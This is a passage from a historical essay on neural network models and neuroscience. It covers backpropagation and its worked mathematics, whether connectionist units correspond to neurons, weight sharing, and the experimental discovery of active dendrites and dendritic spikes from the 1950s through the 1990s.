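These results undermined the hope that many small, local detectors and one trainable unit would be enough, but they did not show that deeper networks would fail. Minsky and Papert expected the extension to more layers to be sterile, though they presented this as an intuitive judgment for others to confirm or reject. In the usual history, their book halted neural network research for more than a decade. Papert compares that history to a fairy tale in which he has been given a part, in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert. Whatever the book's effect, nobody had a good way to train the earlier layers of a deeper network. The perceptron rule needs a target for each unit it trains, and the XOR task supplies a target only for the output.

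### Backpropagation

Hidden units lie between a network's input and output, and the task does not specify their correct activity. In a chapter of the collection *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and his coauthors (1986) describe three responses to the lack of a learning rule for these units. Some researchers let hidden units organize themselves without a target, which did not guarantee that the units would become useful for the task. Others decided in advance what the hidden units should represent. The third response was to find a procedure that could learn what they should represent.

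Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented such a procedure in *Nature*. They noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had found variants independently. The network runs forward from input to output, the procedure measures the error, and it then works backward to determine how much each weight contributed. For a unit *j* that receives inputs *yᵢ* through weights *wⱼᵢ*:

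xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ·yᵢ

yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ))

E = ½·Σⱼ (yⱼ − dⱼ)², summed over the output units

The second line replaces the threshold's jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. With a jump, the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so a tiny change to a weight would almost always leave the error unchanged, and the procedure could not determine which direction would reduce it.

To find the effect of one weight, apply the chain rule. The weight affects the error only through the unit's total input *xⱼ*, and *xⱼ* changes by *yᵢ* for each unit of change in the weight:

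∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ · yᵢ

For an output unit, the first factor is the error times the slope of the curve, (yⱼ − dⱼ)·yⱼ·(1 − yⱼ). A hidden unit has no target, but it affects the error through the units it feeds, so their factors can be passed back through the same weights and added up:

∂E/∂xᵢ = yᵢ·(1 − yᵢ) · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ·∂E/∂xⱼ

In a simple example, one input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds one output unit. The input is 0.8, the weight from the hidden unit to the output is 2, and the offsets give both units a total input of 0, and so an activity of 0.5. The target is 1. At the output, ∂E/∂x is (0.5 − 1) × 0.25 = −0.125. Passing this back through the weight of 2 gives −0.25, and multiplying by the slope of the hidden unit's curve, also 0.25, gives −0.0625. Multiplying by the input of 0.8 gives −0.05 for the first weight. The negative sign means that raising the weight would lower the error, so with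 a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.005.

Because of the weighted sum, each of these steps takes little computation. The derivative of the sum with respect to a weight is the activity on that connection, which the forward run has already computed, and the derivative with respect to an activity is the weight, which the network already stores. Each weight takes about one multiplication going forward and two going back. The obvious alternative, changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the whole network, takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of weights, as *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019) points out. For a million weights, that is about a trillion operations instead of a few million.

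In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that units could combine their inputs with other smooth functions, but that a linear one "greatly simplifies the learning procedure." McCulloch and Pitts had also chosen their physical assumptions for convenience, to suit their logical calculus. The 1986 method could also train a unit with branches. If each branch passed its own weighted sum through its own smooth curve before the soma added the results, the derivative for a weight would need one more factor, the slope of that branch's curve. The calculation is the same as for a network with an extra layer, and it adds little computation per synapse.

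Two demonstrations in the *Nature* paper supported the claim that hidden units could learn useful features. In one, a network learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its center. It needed only two hidden units and took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit's weights for mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern canceled out. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so every half-pattern had a different total and only its mirror image could cancel it.

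The other network learned facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer" from two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the remaining four right. Its hidden units encoded each person's generation and branch of the family, although the input included neither. Unlike the perceptron rule, the procedure was not guaranteed to succeed, because it could get stuck at weights where every small change made the error worse. According to the paper, this happened very rarely, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

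### Were the units supposed to be neurons?

The *Nature* paper states that the procedure, in its current form, "is not a plausible model of learning in brains." In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, published the same year, the psychologists Rumelhart (1986) and James McClelland, who edited the book, described their work as neurally inspired modeling of thought rather than of neurons. A unit in their models could stand for a goal, an action, or a hypothesis, such as one about the identity of a letter or the grammatical role of a word.

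The connectionists still drew on facts about the brain. Neurons are about a million times slower than the parts of a computer, yet people recognize things within a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for only about 100 steps in sequence, so the brain must do a great deal in parallel. The connectionists also took from neuroscience the idea that learning changes the strengths of connections, and they italicized the principle that "the knowledge is in the connections rather than in the units themselves". Rosenblatt's learned value had belonged to a cell, but by 1986 connectionists looked for everything a network had learned in its connections. It takes only one further step to treat the number of synapses in a brain as its number of parameters.

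The editors' one claim about real cells was that a single neuron is unlikely to compute anything much more complex than a single instruction in a digital computer. They presented this as a probable inference and cited no measurements of dendrites to support it. They discussed the geometry of connections between brain regions and conceded that it had had little effect on their models, but they did not consider where on a cell a synapse sits.

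Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, belonged to the same research group and had coauthored a chapter for the collection. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he granted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties but judged most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects." One of his objections was that backpropagation seems to require error signals to travel rapidly back along axons from the synapses, in the opposite direction to spikes. Gardner recalls in *Where are the cores in this thing?* that backpropagation prompted neurobiologists to ask how real networks compute, and mentions critiques by Crick and the neurobiologist Gordon Shepherd.

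*The brain as a blueprint* (2025) lists the standard objections to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation. A separate return path for the errors would avoid sending anything backward along axons, but its connections would need exactly the same strengths as the forward ones. No known mechanism keeps two sets of synapses matched this way, a difficulty called the weight transport problem. Backpropagation also requires exact gradients, makes each layer's corrections depend on the output of the whole network, and separates learning from use, which brains probably don't do.

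Nearly all of these objections concern how the network learns, and would apply even if neurons really did add up their inputs at one point. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* does mention the linear summation of inputs as a simplification, but separately from backpropagation. Some biologists did object to the unit itself. In *Neural Networks*, a symposium account from National Academies Press, the biophysicist Paul Adams argues that a neuron computes a nonlinear function of its inputs, and can compute quite different functions depending on its recent activity and the chemicals acting on it.

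The objections about learning have also weakened since 1989. Several models now represent errors locally and, according to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, perform about as well as ordinary networks on standard tests such as recognizing handwritten digits. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* argues that some form of backpropagation remains a good candidate for learning in the cortex, because cells that seem to signal errors have turned up in people, monkeys, mice and birds. To make backpropagation biologically plausible, the designers of some of these models had to give up the point neuron. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) describes how such models separate feedback from ordinary input, with feedback arriving at the dendrites near the top of a pyramidal cell and ordinary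 input at those near its base.

The reply that units were never meant to be cells works well for a model of how people read words. A unit that stands for a letter might correspond to thousands of neurons, so a mistake about dendrites would not matter much. But philosophers who accept this reply cannot also justify such models by their resemblance to the brain. Berkeley observes in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that philosophers often used this justification, and argues that it does not apply. The same problem arises when people count neurons as units to estimate a brain's computing power. If a unit isn't a cell, the number of cells in a brain is not evidence of how many units would match it.

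### A stored number and a multiplication

The word "weight" can mean a number that training adjusts and the machine stores, or the operation of multiplying an incoming activity by that number and adding the result to a total. A computer engineer would count these separately. In a simple layered network, where every connection has its own weight and each run uses it once, the two counts are equal. A layer with 100 inputs and 10 units has 1,000 connections, so it stores 1,000 weights (leaving aside the offsets) and performs 1,000 multiplications per run. A synapse also seems to both store a strength and apply it, so it is easy to conclude that one synapse is equivalent to one stored number and one multiplication.

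The counts come apart in a convolutional layer, which looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Suppose the image is 6 by 6 pixels and the pattern detector is 3 by 3. The detector fits into the image in 4 × 4 = 16 positions, and the layer has one unit for each. Every unit has nine connections, but all 16 units use the same nine weights:

| Layer with 36 inputs and 16 units | Connections | Multiplications per image | Stored weights |
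|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit connected to every pixel | 576 | 576 | 576 |
| 3 × 3 patches, separate weights | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 × 3 patches, shared weights | 144 | 144 | 9 |

In the last row, 16 connections share each stored weight. Training computes a gradient for each connection and combines the 16 gradients into a single change to the shared weight.

The *Nature* paper on backpropagation used weight sharing. Rumelhart and colleagues showed there that a network with loops, run for three steps, is equivalent to a network with three layers of connections if corresponding weights in all three are equal. They kept the weights equal by averaging the gradients. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used shared weights in a network that read handwritten postal codes. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent parameters. Rosenblatt's A-unit of 1958 had already used one value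 for all its outgoing connections.

Brains have no obvious way to share weights. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* calls weight sharing unbiological, since synapses in different places would have to change together. A piece of cortex doing the job of the small convolutional layer would presumably need 144 synapses, each with its own strength. The two systems would perform the same number of multiplications, but the cortex would seem 16 times as large if its synapses were compared with the layer's parameters, even though both detect the same pattern in the same 16 places. Which count to use depends on whether the comparison is about memory or computation.

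The gap is even wider in a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, because the same stored weights process every word or word fragment in a text. Transformers also compute how strongly each position should draw on the others for each new text, so some of their weighted sums use multipliers that are not stored parameters. The units themselves have changed much less, and current networks still use weighted sums.

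## Evidence for dendritic spikes before 1994

A passive dendrite can only weaken and delay signals, but one with enough voltage-gated channels can amplify them or fire a spike of its own. Physiologists began to report dendritic spikes in 1955, using electrodes outside the cells, and by 1971 they had recorded them from inside dendrites. Students still learned that dendrites were passive cables, as in the theory that the biophysicist Wilfrid Rall published in the late 1950s. In the textbook chapter *Voltage-Dependent Events in the Dendritic Tree*, Christof Koch describes the passive model as "taught in all the textbooks" and finds this paradoxical, because some of the earliest recordings from inside neurons had shown active responses.

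### Recordings from outside the cells

In the hippocampus, the somas of pyramidal cells lie at one depth and their main dendrites run in parallel. An electrode lowered in steps therefore records from the same part of many cells at each depth, and it picks up a negative voltage where positive current flows into them. Cragg and Hamlyn (1955), working on rabbits, and Per Andersen (1960) stimulated fibers that end on the dendrites. They found a sharp negative wave that appeared first among the dendrites and later near the somas, and interpreted it as a spike traveling along the dendrites. Górski, Veltz and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic sodium spikes endow neurons with inverse firing rate response*, count these recordings among the first evidence of dendritic spikes.

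In *Properties of dendrites; apical dendrites of the cat cortex*, Clare and Bishop (1955) held that dendrites were active but did not spike. They regarded the all-or-none spike as a special case found in axons. They thought dendrites gave a more primitive response that faded with distance and left no refractory period, the pause after a spike during which a membrane cannot fire again. A wave summed over hundreds of cells could hardly settle the matter, because many small graded responses can add up to the same voltage as a few full spikes.

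The dispute moved to the cerebellum in 1968. Its Purkinje cells have broad, flat dendritic trees that reach toward the surface, where thin axons called parallel fibers run through them and form synapses. In *Dendritic spikes and their inhibition in alligator Purkinje cells*, Llinas, Nicholson and colleagues (1968) reported that activity in these fibers made the outer dendrites fire. Earlier activity in the fibers could prevent this, apparently by exciting inhibitory cells that contact the dendrites. According to James Bower's *The 40-year history of modeling active dendrites in cerebellar Purkinje cells*, the evidence consisted of delays between the waves recorded at different depths, and Calvin and Hellerstein challenged it immediately. Delays alone don't show that dendrites fire, because a signal that spreads passively along a cable is also delayed.

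The polarity of the waves was harder to explain without dendritic spikes. Current that enters a passive dendrite at its synapses has to leave elsewhere along the cell, so the fluid outside should be negative near the synapses and positive farther down. Llinas and Hess (1976), in *Tetrodotoxin-resistant dendritic spikes in avian Purkinje cells*, note that in most vertebrates the wave turns positive about 100 micrometers below the surface. In alligators and pigeons, it stays negative and arrives later at greater depths, as it would if the place where current enters were moving toward the soma.

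### Small spikes seen from the soma

An electrode inside a cell records from that cell rather than summing over many, but until the 1970s most such electrodes ended up in or near the soma. In *The behaviour of chromatolysed motoneurones studied by intracellular recording*, Eccles, Libet and Young (1958) studied motoneurons, the spinal cells that drive muscles, after cutting their axons. The injury causes chromatolysis, in which the soma swells and its protein-making material breaks up. In these cells, synaptic input too weak for a full spike often set off small, spikelike responses, which Eccles and colleagues attributed to the dendrites.

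An injured cell, however, may have excitable dendrites that a healthy one lacks. McIntyre, Bradley and Brock (1959), in *Responses of Motoneurons Undergoing Chromatolysis*, also disputed where the small responses arose. They found the outer dendrites less responsive than normal and a lower threshold nearer the center, probably in the soma and the thick dendrites next to it. If they were right, the small responses provide little evidence about the finer branches, where most of the synapses are.

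Alden Spencer and Eric Kandel avoided the problem of injury by recording from hippocampal pyramidal cells with intact axons. In 1961 they described "fast prepotentials", brief jumps of a few millivolts that often came just before a full spike and sometimes occurred alone. They proposed that a patch of the main dendrite, perhaps where it forks, fires first and boosts the effect of distant synapses. However, recordings from the soma alone could not rule out a spike in a neighboring cell connected by an electrical junction, or a spike in the cell's own axon that failed to invade the soma.

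### Electrodes inside Purkinje dendrites

Llinas and Nicholson (1971), in *Electrophysiological Properties of Dendrites and Somata in Alligator Purkinje Cells*, inserted electrodes directly into the dendrites of Purkinje cells in spectacled caimans (the "alligators" of the title). Some dendrites were only 4 to 6 micrometers across where the electrode entered, and it went in most easily at a fork. Some electrodes contained a fluorescent dye that cannot cross membranes, so the brightest spot in the tissue afterward marked the recording site. The dye established the location beyond doubt in five cases, and Llinas and Nicholson recorded more than 50 dendritic spikes in total.

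A typical spike was about 70 mV high and lasted about 10 milliseconds, roughly ten times as long as a spike in an axon. Its rising phase had notches, and one record had five separate inflections. As the experimenters strengthened the shock to the parallel fibers, new components appeared in sudden steps. When they injected current to hold the voltage down, the components disappeared one by one. Llinas and Nicholson concluded that several patches of a dendrite fire separately, with less excitable membrane between them, and that the electrode records their sum.

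They could also rule out the soma as the source. Spikes sent backward up the axon measured about 80 mV in the soma of one cell but only about 15 mV in the outer dendrite of another. A spike that shrinks this much before reaching the dendrite cannot account for a 70 mV event there. Injecting current through the electrode also triggered dendritic spikes, without any synaptic input. Electrical shocks activate fibers more synchronously than natural stimuli do, but touching the animals or moving their joints usually produced the same type of spike in recordings from just outside the dendrites.

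In 1971, it was still unclear how dendrites produced spikes and whether mammalian dendrites did so too. To study the mechanism, Llinas and Hess bathed the cerebellum of pigeons in tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, until neither the parallel fibers nor the Purkinje cells' axons responded to shocks. The dendrites still fired, with smaller spikes that lasted up to 40 milliseconds. Cobalt or manganese, which block calcium channels, abolished these spikes, so they depended on calcium. Neither metal stopped spikes in the parallel fibers or the Purkinje axons, which showed that the treatment had not simply poisoned the tissue.

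This experiment also had a weakness. Llinas and Hess had added a second drug that reduces potassium currents, which normally pull the voltage back down. They acknowledged that this drug made the calcium spikes more conspicuous, and that calcium currents alone might not normally produce full-size spikes.

### Slices of mammalian brain

Recording from a thin slice of brain kept alive in a dish avoids the heartbeat and breathing movements that can dislodge an electrode. In *Intradendritic recordings from hippocampal neurons*, Wong, Prince and Basbaum (1979) recorded from inside the dendrites of pyramidal cells in guinea pig slices and confirmed the recording sites under the microscope. Injected current or synaptic input could make the dendrites fire bursts of fast, low-threshold spikes and slow, high-threshold spikes. Tetrodotoxin blocked the fast spikes, but direct stimulation still evoked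 slow ones.

The fast spikes could have started at the soma and traveled back into the dendrite, since tetrodotoxin would block those as well. Finding where a spike begins requires two electrodes in one cell. Wong and colleagues had two pairs of recordings that they presumed came from the soma and dendrite of the same cell. In both pairs, exciting either site made it burst, and the slow voltage change seemed to set off a burst at the other. Dendritic bursts might therefore amplify a cell's inputs, but the evidence was limited to these two pairs. More importantly, even synaptic stimulation strong enough to fire the cell did not normally make the dendrites burst, at least in a dish.

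A year later, Llinas and Mutsuyuki Sugimori published the work that convinced most specialists. Hounsgaard and Häusser (2012) introduce a reprint of it in *Probing the functional properties of mammalian dendrites*. Llinas and Sugimori used slices of mammalian cerebellum and a microscope that makes unstained dendrites visible. They could sometimes follow a dendrite from the soma and choose where to insert the electrode, but they said that they more often inserted it without seeing the dendrite and judged the position from the electrode's depth. The stable recordings were mostly from thick dendrites, up to 10 micrometers across near the forks.

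They found that fast sodium spikes arose at or near the soma and were much weaker by the time they reached the dendrites. The dendrites themselves produced a sustained calcium plateau under weak stimulation and large calcium spikes under stronger stimulation. Both responses persisted in tetrodotoxin, and both disappeared when they blocked calcium channels or removed calcium from the bath. Häusser argues that dendrites had to be able to fire on their own, because the calcium spikes were strongest in the outer dendrites and the sodium spikes were strongest at the soma.

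Later work corrected some details, showing for example that calcium channels also occur outside the dendrites and that sodium channels in the axon drive much of the spontaneous firing. The main result has held up, but it was about Purkinje cells, and nobody could assume that pyramidal cells in the cortex have the same channels in the same places.

### Logic in dendrites, on paper

Theorists had meanwhile begun to work out what a neuron could compute with its branches. In the early 1980s, Koch, Tomaso Poggio and Vincent Torre showed that branches can compute even without spikes. They considered inhibitory synapses whose current stops at the resting voltage. These synapses do not change the voltage of a resting cell, but they open a leak through which excitatory current escapes. If the excitatory and inhibitory conductances are *r* and *s* times the resting leak, a patch of membrane settles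 at 65 × *r*/(1 + *r* + *s*) mV above rest. Because *s* is in the denominator, inhibition divides the response, most effectively when it is on the same branch as the excitation or on the path from there to the soma.

A simple model neuron with a soma and two branches shows the effect of synaptic position. The soma and each branch have the same leak conductance, and a conductance of that size connects each branch to the soma. One branch receives excitatory input A and inhibitory input B, and the other receives excitatory input C and inhibitory input D. Each excitatory synapse has a conductance equal to the leak, and each inhibitory synapse has ten times that conductance. The soma fires at 5 mV above rest.

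| Active inputs | Voltage at the soma, above rest | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 mV | fires |
| A and B, same branch | 2.1 mV | silent |
| A and D, different branches | 8.4 mV | fires |
| A, B, C and D | 3.5 mV | silent |

The cell computes "A and not B, or C and not D". Inhibition vetoes one branch here, whereas in McCulloch and Pitts's model it vetoed the whole neuron. No single threshold unit can compute this, for the same reason that none can perform Cazé's task with two pairs of inputs. It would have to stay silent for A with B and for C with D, but fire for A with D and for C with B.

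Koch, Poggio and Torre applied the idea to retinal cells that respond to movement in one direction. Inhibition cancels the response to movement in the wrong direction if it arrives together with the excitation. The physics was standard, but it was uncertain whether real inhibitory synapses were in the right places and active at the right times.

John Miller, Rall and John Rinzel went further in 1985 and assumed that the heads of dendritic spines had voltage-gated channels of their own. In their model a synapse could make its spine fire and so deliver much more current to the dendrite, but only if the resistance of the spine's neck was neither too low nor too high. If it was too low, charge drained into the dendrite before the spine reached threshold, and if it was too high, the spine fired but hardly any current got out. In 1987 Gordon Shepherd and Robert Brayton showed in simulations that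 a few such spines could act as logic gates. Nobody could record from a spine at the time, so the excitable channels were a guess.

Bartlett Mel's 1992 simulations had firmer support because they relied on measured properties of NMDA receptors. Physiologists had found in the 1980s that these receptors pass current only if they have bound neurotransmitter and the membrane around them is already depolarized. Current through one synapse therefore helps depolarize the membrane nearby, which lets active neighboring synapses pass more current. Mel's model of a cortical pyramidal cell responded more strongly when active synapses were clustered than when the same number were scattered over the dendritic tree. Clusters could also be too large, because a strongly depolarized branch leaves little voltage to drive further current. Mel suggested that a cell could use this sensitivity to clustering to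 recognize patterns, if synapses that were often active together were on the same branch. The simulation could not test whether axons in a real cortex arrange their synapses this way.

### Why the passive picture lasted

Part of the reason was practical. Dendrites are so small that researchers had inferred most of their electrical properties from recordings at the soma (Stuart and Spruston, 1995, *Probing dendritic function with patch pipettes*). To record from a dendrite, they usually had to push a sharp glass electrode blindly into tissue. The puncture made the membrane leak, and experimenters could not record from two places on the same neuron at once (Poolos and Jones, 2004, *Patch-Clamp Recording from Neuronal Dendrites*). A leak drains charge and may hide a weak dendritic spike, but it can also depolarize a cell and make it fire when it otherwise would not. A skeptic could therefore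 blame the electrode for almost any unusual response.

Passive cables were also much easier to work with. In a linear cable the responses to injected currents add, so a theorist can calculate the effect of each input separately and add the results to find the effect of any combination. With voltage-gated channels, the theorist has to simulate each combination separately, and 20 inputs that are either on or off have about a million combinations. The theorist also has to choose how many channels to put in each part of the dendrite, and nobody had measured this for most dendrites.

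Rall and Shepherd explored active dendrites in a 1968 theoretical study of the olfactory bulb, and the 1985 work on excitable spines was partly Rall's. Many people nevertheless took his use of passive cables to mean that he believed dendrites are passive. Segev, Rinzel and Shepherd (1995) emphatically reject this reading in their introduction to his collected papers, *The Theoretical Foundation of Dendritic Function*. They also point out that most network models in 1995 still treated neurons as isopotential, which left out even passive cable properties.

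There was also a good scientific reason to use passive models. Koch thinks that the nonlinear effects will not matter under many physiological conditions, and that cable properties shape dendritic spikes when they do occur. A passive model was a reasonable approximation for weak inputs, but it was a mistake to infer from its success that dendrites could do nothing else.

Hounsgaard remembers the period differently from Koch and writes that after 1980 passive dendrites "soon belonged to the past even in spinal motoneurons". The two accounts are compatible if they describe different groups. Specialists working with slices changed their minds within a few years, while the older view persisted in textbooks and network models.

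### What the 1990s could still discover

Dendritic spikes were discovered before the 1990s. Llinas and Nicholson had good evidence for them in reptiles in 1971, and by 1980 the evidence from mammalian Purkinje cells was hard to doubt. Wong and colleagues had shown that the dendrites of pyramidal cells could fire, but not that they normally did.

It was still unclear where spikes start in pyramidal cells and whether ordinary synaptic input can trigger them in the dendrites first. To find out, experimenters needed to record from two known places on the same cell with less damaging electrodes. The phrase "discovery in the 1990s" fairly describes those measurements and the wider acceptance that followed.

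McCulloch and Pitts could not have known about dendritic spikes in 1943, nine years before the first recordings from inside motoneurons. But the main Purkinje cell paper was six years old when Rumelhart and McClelland wrote in 1986 that a single neuron was unlikely to compute much more than one computer instruction. The paper was a reason to look at dendrites before making that claim, though it did not refute it, because it left open what cortical cells do with ordinary input.

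## Direct recordings from dendrites, 1994 to 2000

Two techniques made such measurements practical in the early 1990s. Infrared video let physiologists see living dendrites, and patch electrodes let them record from the soma and a dendrite of the same cell without piercing the membrane. Over the next few years they mapped the channels in dendrites, followed spikes from one part of a cell to another, and worked out how dendritic spikes arise. They also found that some dendrites added their inputs in a surprisingly simple way.

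### Infrared video and patch electrodes

Living neurons in a slice are almost transparent, and the tissue around them scatters visible light. In 1990, Hans-Ulrich Dodt and Walter Zieglgänsberger made them visible without a stain by combining near-infrared light with differential interference contrast. Differential interference contrast turns small differences in refractive index into light and shade, so a dendrite looks like a ridge lit from one side. Davie, Kole and colleagues (2006), in *Dendritic patch-clamp recording*, explain that infrared light scatters less because of its longer wavelength, so a camera can capture images from deeper in the slice. They write that, as a general rule, researchers can patch-clamp any structure they can see.

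A patch electrode is a glass pipette with an open tip that sticks to the membrane. Stuart and Spruston describe how to attach one to a dendrite. The experimenter gently pushes fluid out of the tip while moving the pipette through the slice, and stops when the tip touches the dendrite. Slight suction then seals the membrane to the glass with a resistance of more than 5 gigaohms, so hardly any current leaks past the tip. The experimenter can leave the patch of membrane intact and record the channels in it, or break it with a pulse of suction and measure the voltage inside the dendrite. The method works on dendrites as thin as about 1 micrometer.

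Kim and Connors had recently used patch electrodes in the rat cortex to record from dendrites 100 to 500 micrometers from the soma. They confirmed the recording sites by measuring the electrode's position and staining the cell, as they describe in *Apical dendrites of the neocortex* (1993). Most of the cells had a distinct swelling around the presumed recording site. With infrared video, experimenters could choose an ordinary stretch of dendrite and then place a second or third electrode elsewhere on the same cell.

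### Spikes that travel back into the dendrites

Greg Stuart and Bert Sakmann, at the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg, published the key experiment in 1994. In slices of rat cortex, they recorded from pyramidal cells in layer 5, the second deepest of the cortex's six layers. Each cell has a thick apical dendrite that rises toward the surface of the cortex and thinner basal dendrites around its base.

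Small patches of membrane from the apical dendrite contained voltage-gated sodium channels, so the dendrite had the means to produce a spike. Stuart and Sakmann then triggered spikes while recording from the soma and dendrite together, and the spikes reached the soma first. When they placed the second electrode on the axon instead, the spike appeared there before the soma. In such recordings from four-week-old rats, the dendritic electrode was 270 micrometers from the soma and the axonal one was 17 micrometers away.

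A spike could enter the dendrites passively, shrinking as it spreads, or channels along the way could regenerate it. To find out which happened, experimenters first recorded a normal spike with one electrode on the soma and another on a dendrite. They then blocked the sodium channels with tetrodotoxin and used the somatic electrode to make the soma's voltage rise and fall in the same way. In a hippocampal pyramidal cell, this artificial spike was much smaller than the real one at an electrode 210 micrometers from the soma, so sodium channels in the dendrite must have boosted the real spike. In a Purkinje cell, the real and artificial spikes were about the same size 50 micrometers from the soma. Purkinje dendrites have few sodium channels, and spikes from the soma spread into them passively.

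Spikes also start in the axon in dopamine cells of the substantia nigra, a region deep in the brain, even though they often appear in a dendrite before the soma. Staining showed that in these cases the axon grew out of the dendrite that held the electrode. A synapse on that dendrite has a shorter route to the axon than one on any other dendrite, which gives it an advantage in triggering spikes.

In *Activity-Dependent Action Potential Invasion and Calcium Influx into Hippocampal CA1 Dendrites*, Spruston, Schiller and colleagues (1995) recorded from the soma and dendrite and imaged calcium inside the cell. They found that the first backpropagating spikes in a rapid series traveled far into the dendrites, but later ones did so less reliably, partly because they failed at branch points.

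When experimenters stimulated the upper layers of the cortex more intensely, the apical dendrite of a layer 5 cell could respond before the soma fired. But in simultaneous recordings from the dendrite, soma and axon, the fast sodium spike still started in the axon. The dendrite's response often died out on its way to the soma.

These results support part of the assumption that a neuron has one nonlinearity, at its output. As in a point neuron, a single site determines whether the cell sends a spike to other cells. But the finding that spikes start in the axon does not by itself show whether inputs add linearly, and dendrites can contain further nonlinearities. Backpropagation also differs from the reset in an integrate-and-fire model. The reset affects the whole cell, while a backpropagating spike briefly interrupts the summing of inputs only in the parts of the cell it reaches.

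### Channels that amplify and channels that damp

In 1995, Jeffrey Magee and Daniel Johnston recorded the currents through single channels in the apical dendrites of hippocampal pyramidal cells from rats two to eight weeks old. They sealed electrodes onto patches of dendritic membrane up to 350 micrometers from the soma. Every patch contained sodium channels, from two to more than 20, and about 80% contained calcium channels. The sodium channels began to open when the membrane voltage was around −50 mV. Low-threshold calcium channels predominated in the dendrites and high-threshold ones at the soma.

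In another experiment, Magee and Johnston found that synaptic inputs too weak to fire the cell could open some of the sodium and calcium channels. This contradicts strictly linear addition, because one input can change how many channels open in response to the next. The deviation might still be small. Stuart and Spruston wrote in 1995 that nobody yet knew how much the channels boosted synaptic signals. They suggested injecting a brief current shaped like a synaptic one into the dendrite, measuring the voltage at the soma, and repeating the measurement with the channels blocked.

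Two years later, Dax Hoffman, Magee, Johnston and a colleague explained why these dendrites do not fire more readily. They found a high density of A-type potassium channels, which open quickly when the voltage rises and let out current that lowers it again. The density increased about fivefold from the soma to 350 micrometers out along the apical dendrite. These channels weakened synaptic signals, reduced backpropagating spikes, and made it harder for spikes to start in the dendrite. When the researchers blocked the channels with a drug, backpropagating spikes grew and the dendrites could start their own spikes.

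Because A-type potassium channels are unevenly distributed, they oppose a rapid rise in voltage more strongly when an input arrives far from the soma than when it arrives close by. This contradicts the point-neuron model's assumption that an input's position does not matter. A dendrite full of sodium channels can also look passive in many experiments, because the potassium channels cancel much of the sodium channels' amplification when the input is modest.

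### Sodium spikes in the dendrites

If enough synapses on a branch act together, they can overcome this damping and produce a sodium spike:

1. The synaptic current raises the voltage of the branch until its sodium channels begin to open.
2. Sodium enters, raises the voltage further and opens more channels.
3. The sodium channels inactivate and potassium channels open, which ends the spike within a few milliseconds.
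4. Current flows into the neighboring membrane and may start a spike there, unless too few sodium channels are available or the dendrite widens or joins a larger one, so that the current has more membrane to charge.

Nace Golding and Nelson Spruston recorded dendritic sodium spikes in hippocampal pyramidal cells in 1998 and found that they did not always trigger a spike in the axon. According to *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), these spikes can occur throughout the dendritic tree and often affect only a small part of it. A dendritic sodium spike can therefore amplify inputs on its own branch while the soma receives only a modest signal.

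Górski and colleagues later simulated a cell in which spikes started at many places along a dendrite. Most raised the voltage at the soma by only a few millivolts. Membrane that has just fired cannot fire again immediately, so two spikes that met head-on cancelled each other. As a result, making the inputs more synchronous could lower the cell's firing rate, whereas it usually raised the rate of a point neuron with comparable inputs. The difference depended on synaptic strength, because weak inputs still had to arrive together to start a spike.

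Dendritic sodium spikes contradict the point-neuron model's assumptions that inputs add linearly and that the neuron has a single nonlinearity. They also make the position of inputs matter, because inputs must be on the same stretch of dendrite to push it over its threshold.

### Spike timing and synaptic strength

A backpropagating spike signals to the synapses it reaches that the cell has fired. Hebb's postulate, that a synapse strengthens when its input helps to fire the cell, requires some signal of this kind because the firing must affect the synapse. The spike carries no information about whether the firing was correct, and it is unrelated to the training method called backpropagation.

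Henry Markram, Sakmann and two colleagues tested the idea in 1997 on pairs of connected layer 5 pyramidal cells in slices from young rats. They made both cells fire repeatedly and controlled the interval between their spikes. The connection became stronger when the sending cell's input arrived 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell's spike, and weaker when it arrived 10 milliseconds after. An interval of 100 milliseconds had no lasting effect. Hebb's rule does not distinguish the two orders if it uses average firing rates.

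The mechanism probably relies on NMDA receptors, which need both neurotransmitter and depolarization to let in calcium. Input that arrives just before a spike leaves neurotransmitter on the receptors. The backpropagating spike then depolarizes the synapse, and the receptors let in calcium, which starts the chemical changes that strengthen the connection. Magee and Johnston found support for this explanation in hippocampal cells the same year. When they applied tetrodotoxin to a dendrite to stop spikes from entering it, pairing spikes with synaptic input no longer strengthened the synapses.

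Markram and colleagues' timing rule doesn't contradict any of the three point-neuron assumptions, because it describes how weights change rather than how the cell combines its inputs. Modelers can apply it to an integrate-and-fire neuron by comparing the times of input and output spikes. But if learning requires a backpropagating spike, synapses on branches that the spike doesn't reach must learn in some other way. Two synapses with identical histories could then end up with different weights because of where they are on the dendrites.

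### Bursts from paired inputs

The apical dendrite of a layer 5 cell ends in a tuft of branches near the surface, often more than half a millimeter from the soma. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, showed how inputs to the tuft could have a large effect, although such inputs had seemed too far away to matter much. They kept slices from the touch area of rat cortex at 34 °C and placed up to three electrodes on one cell.

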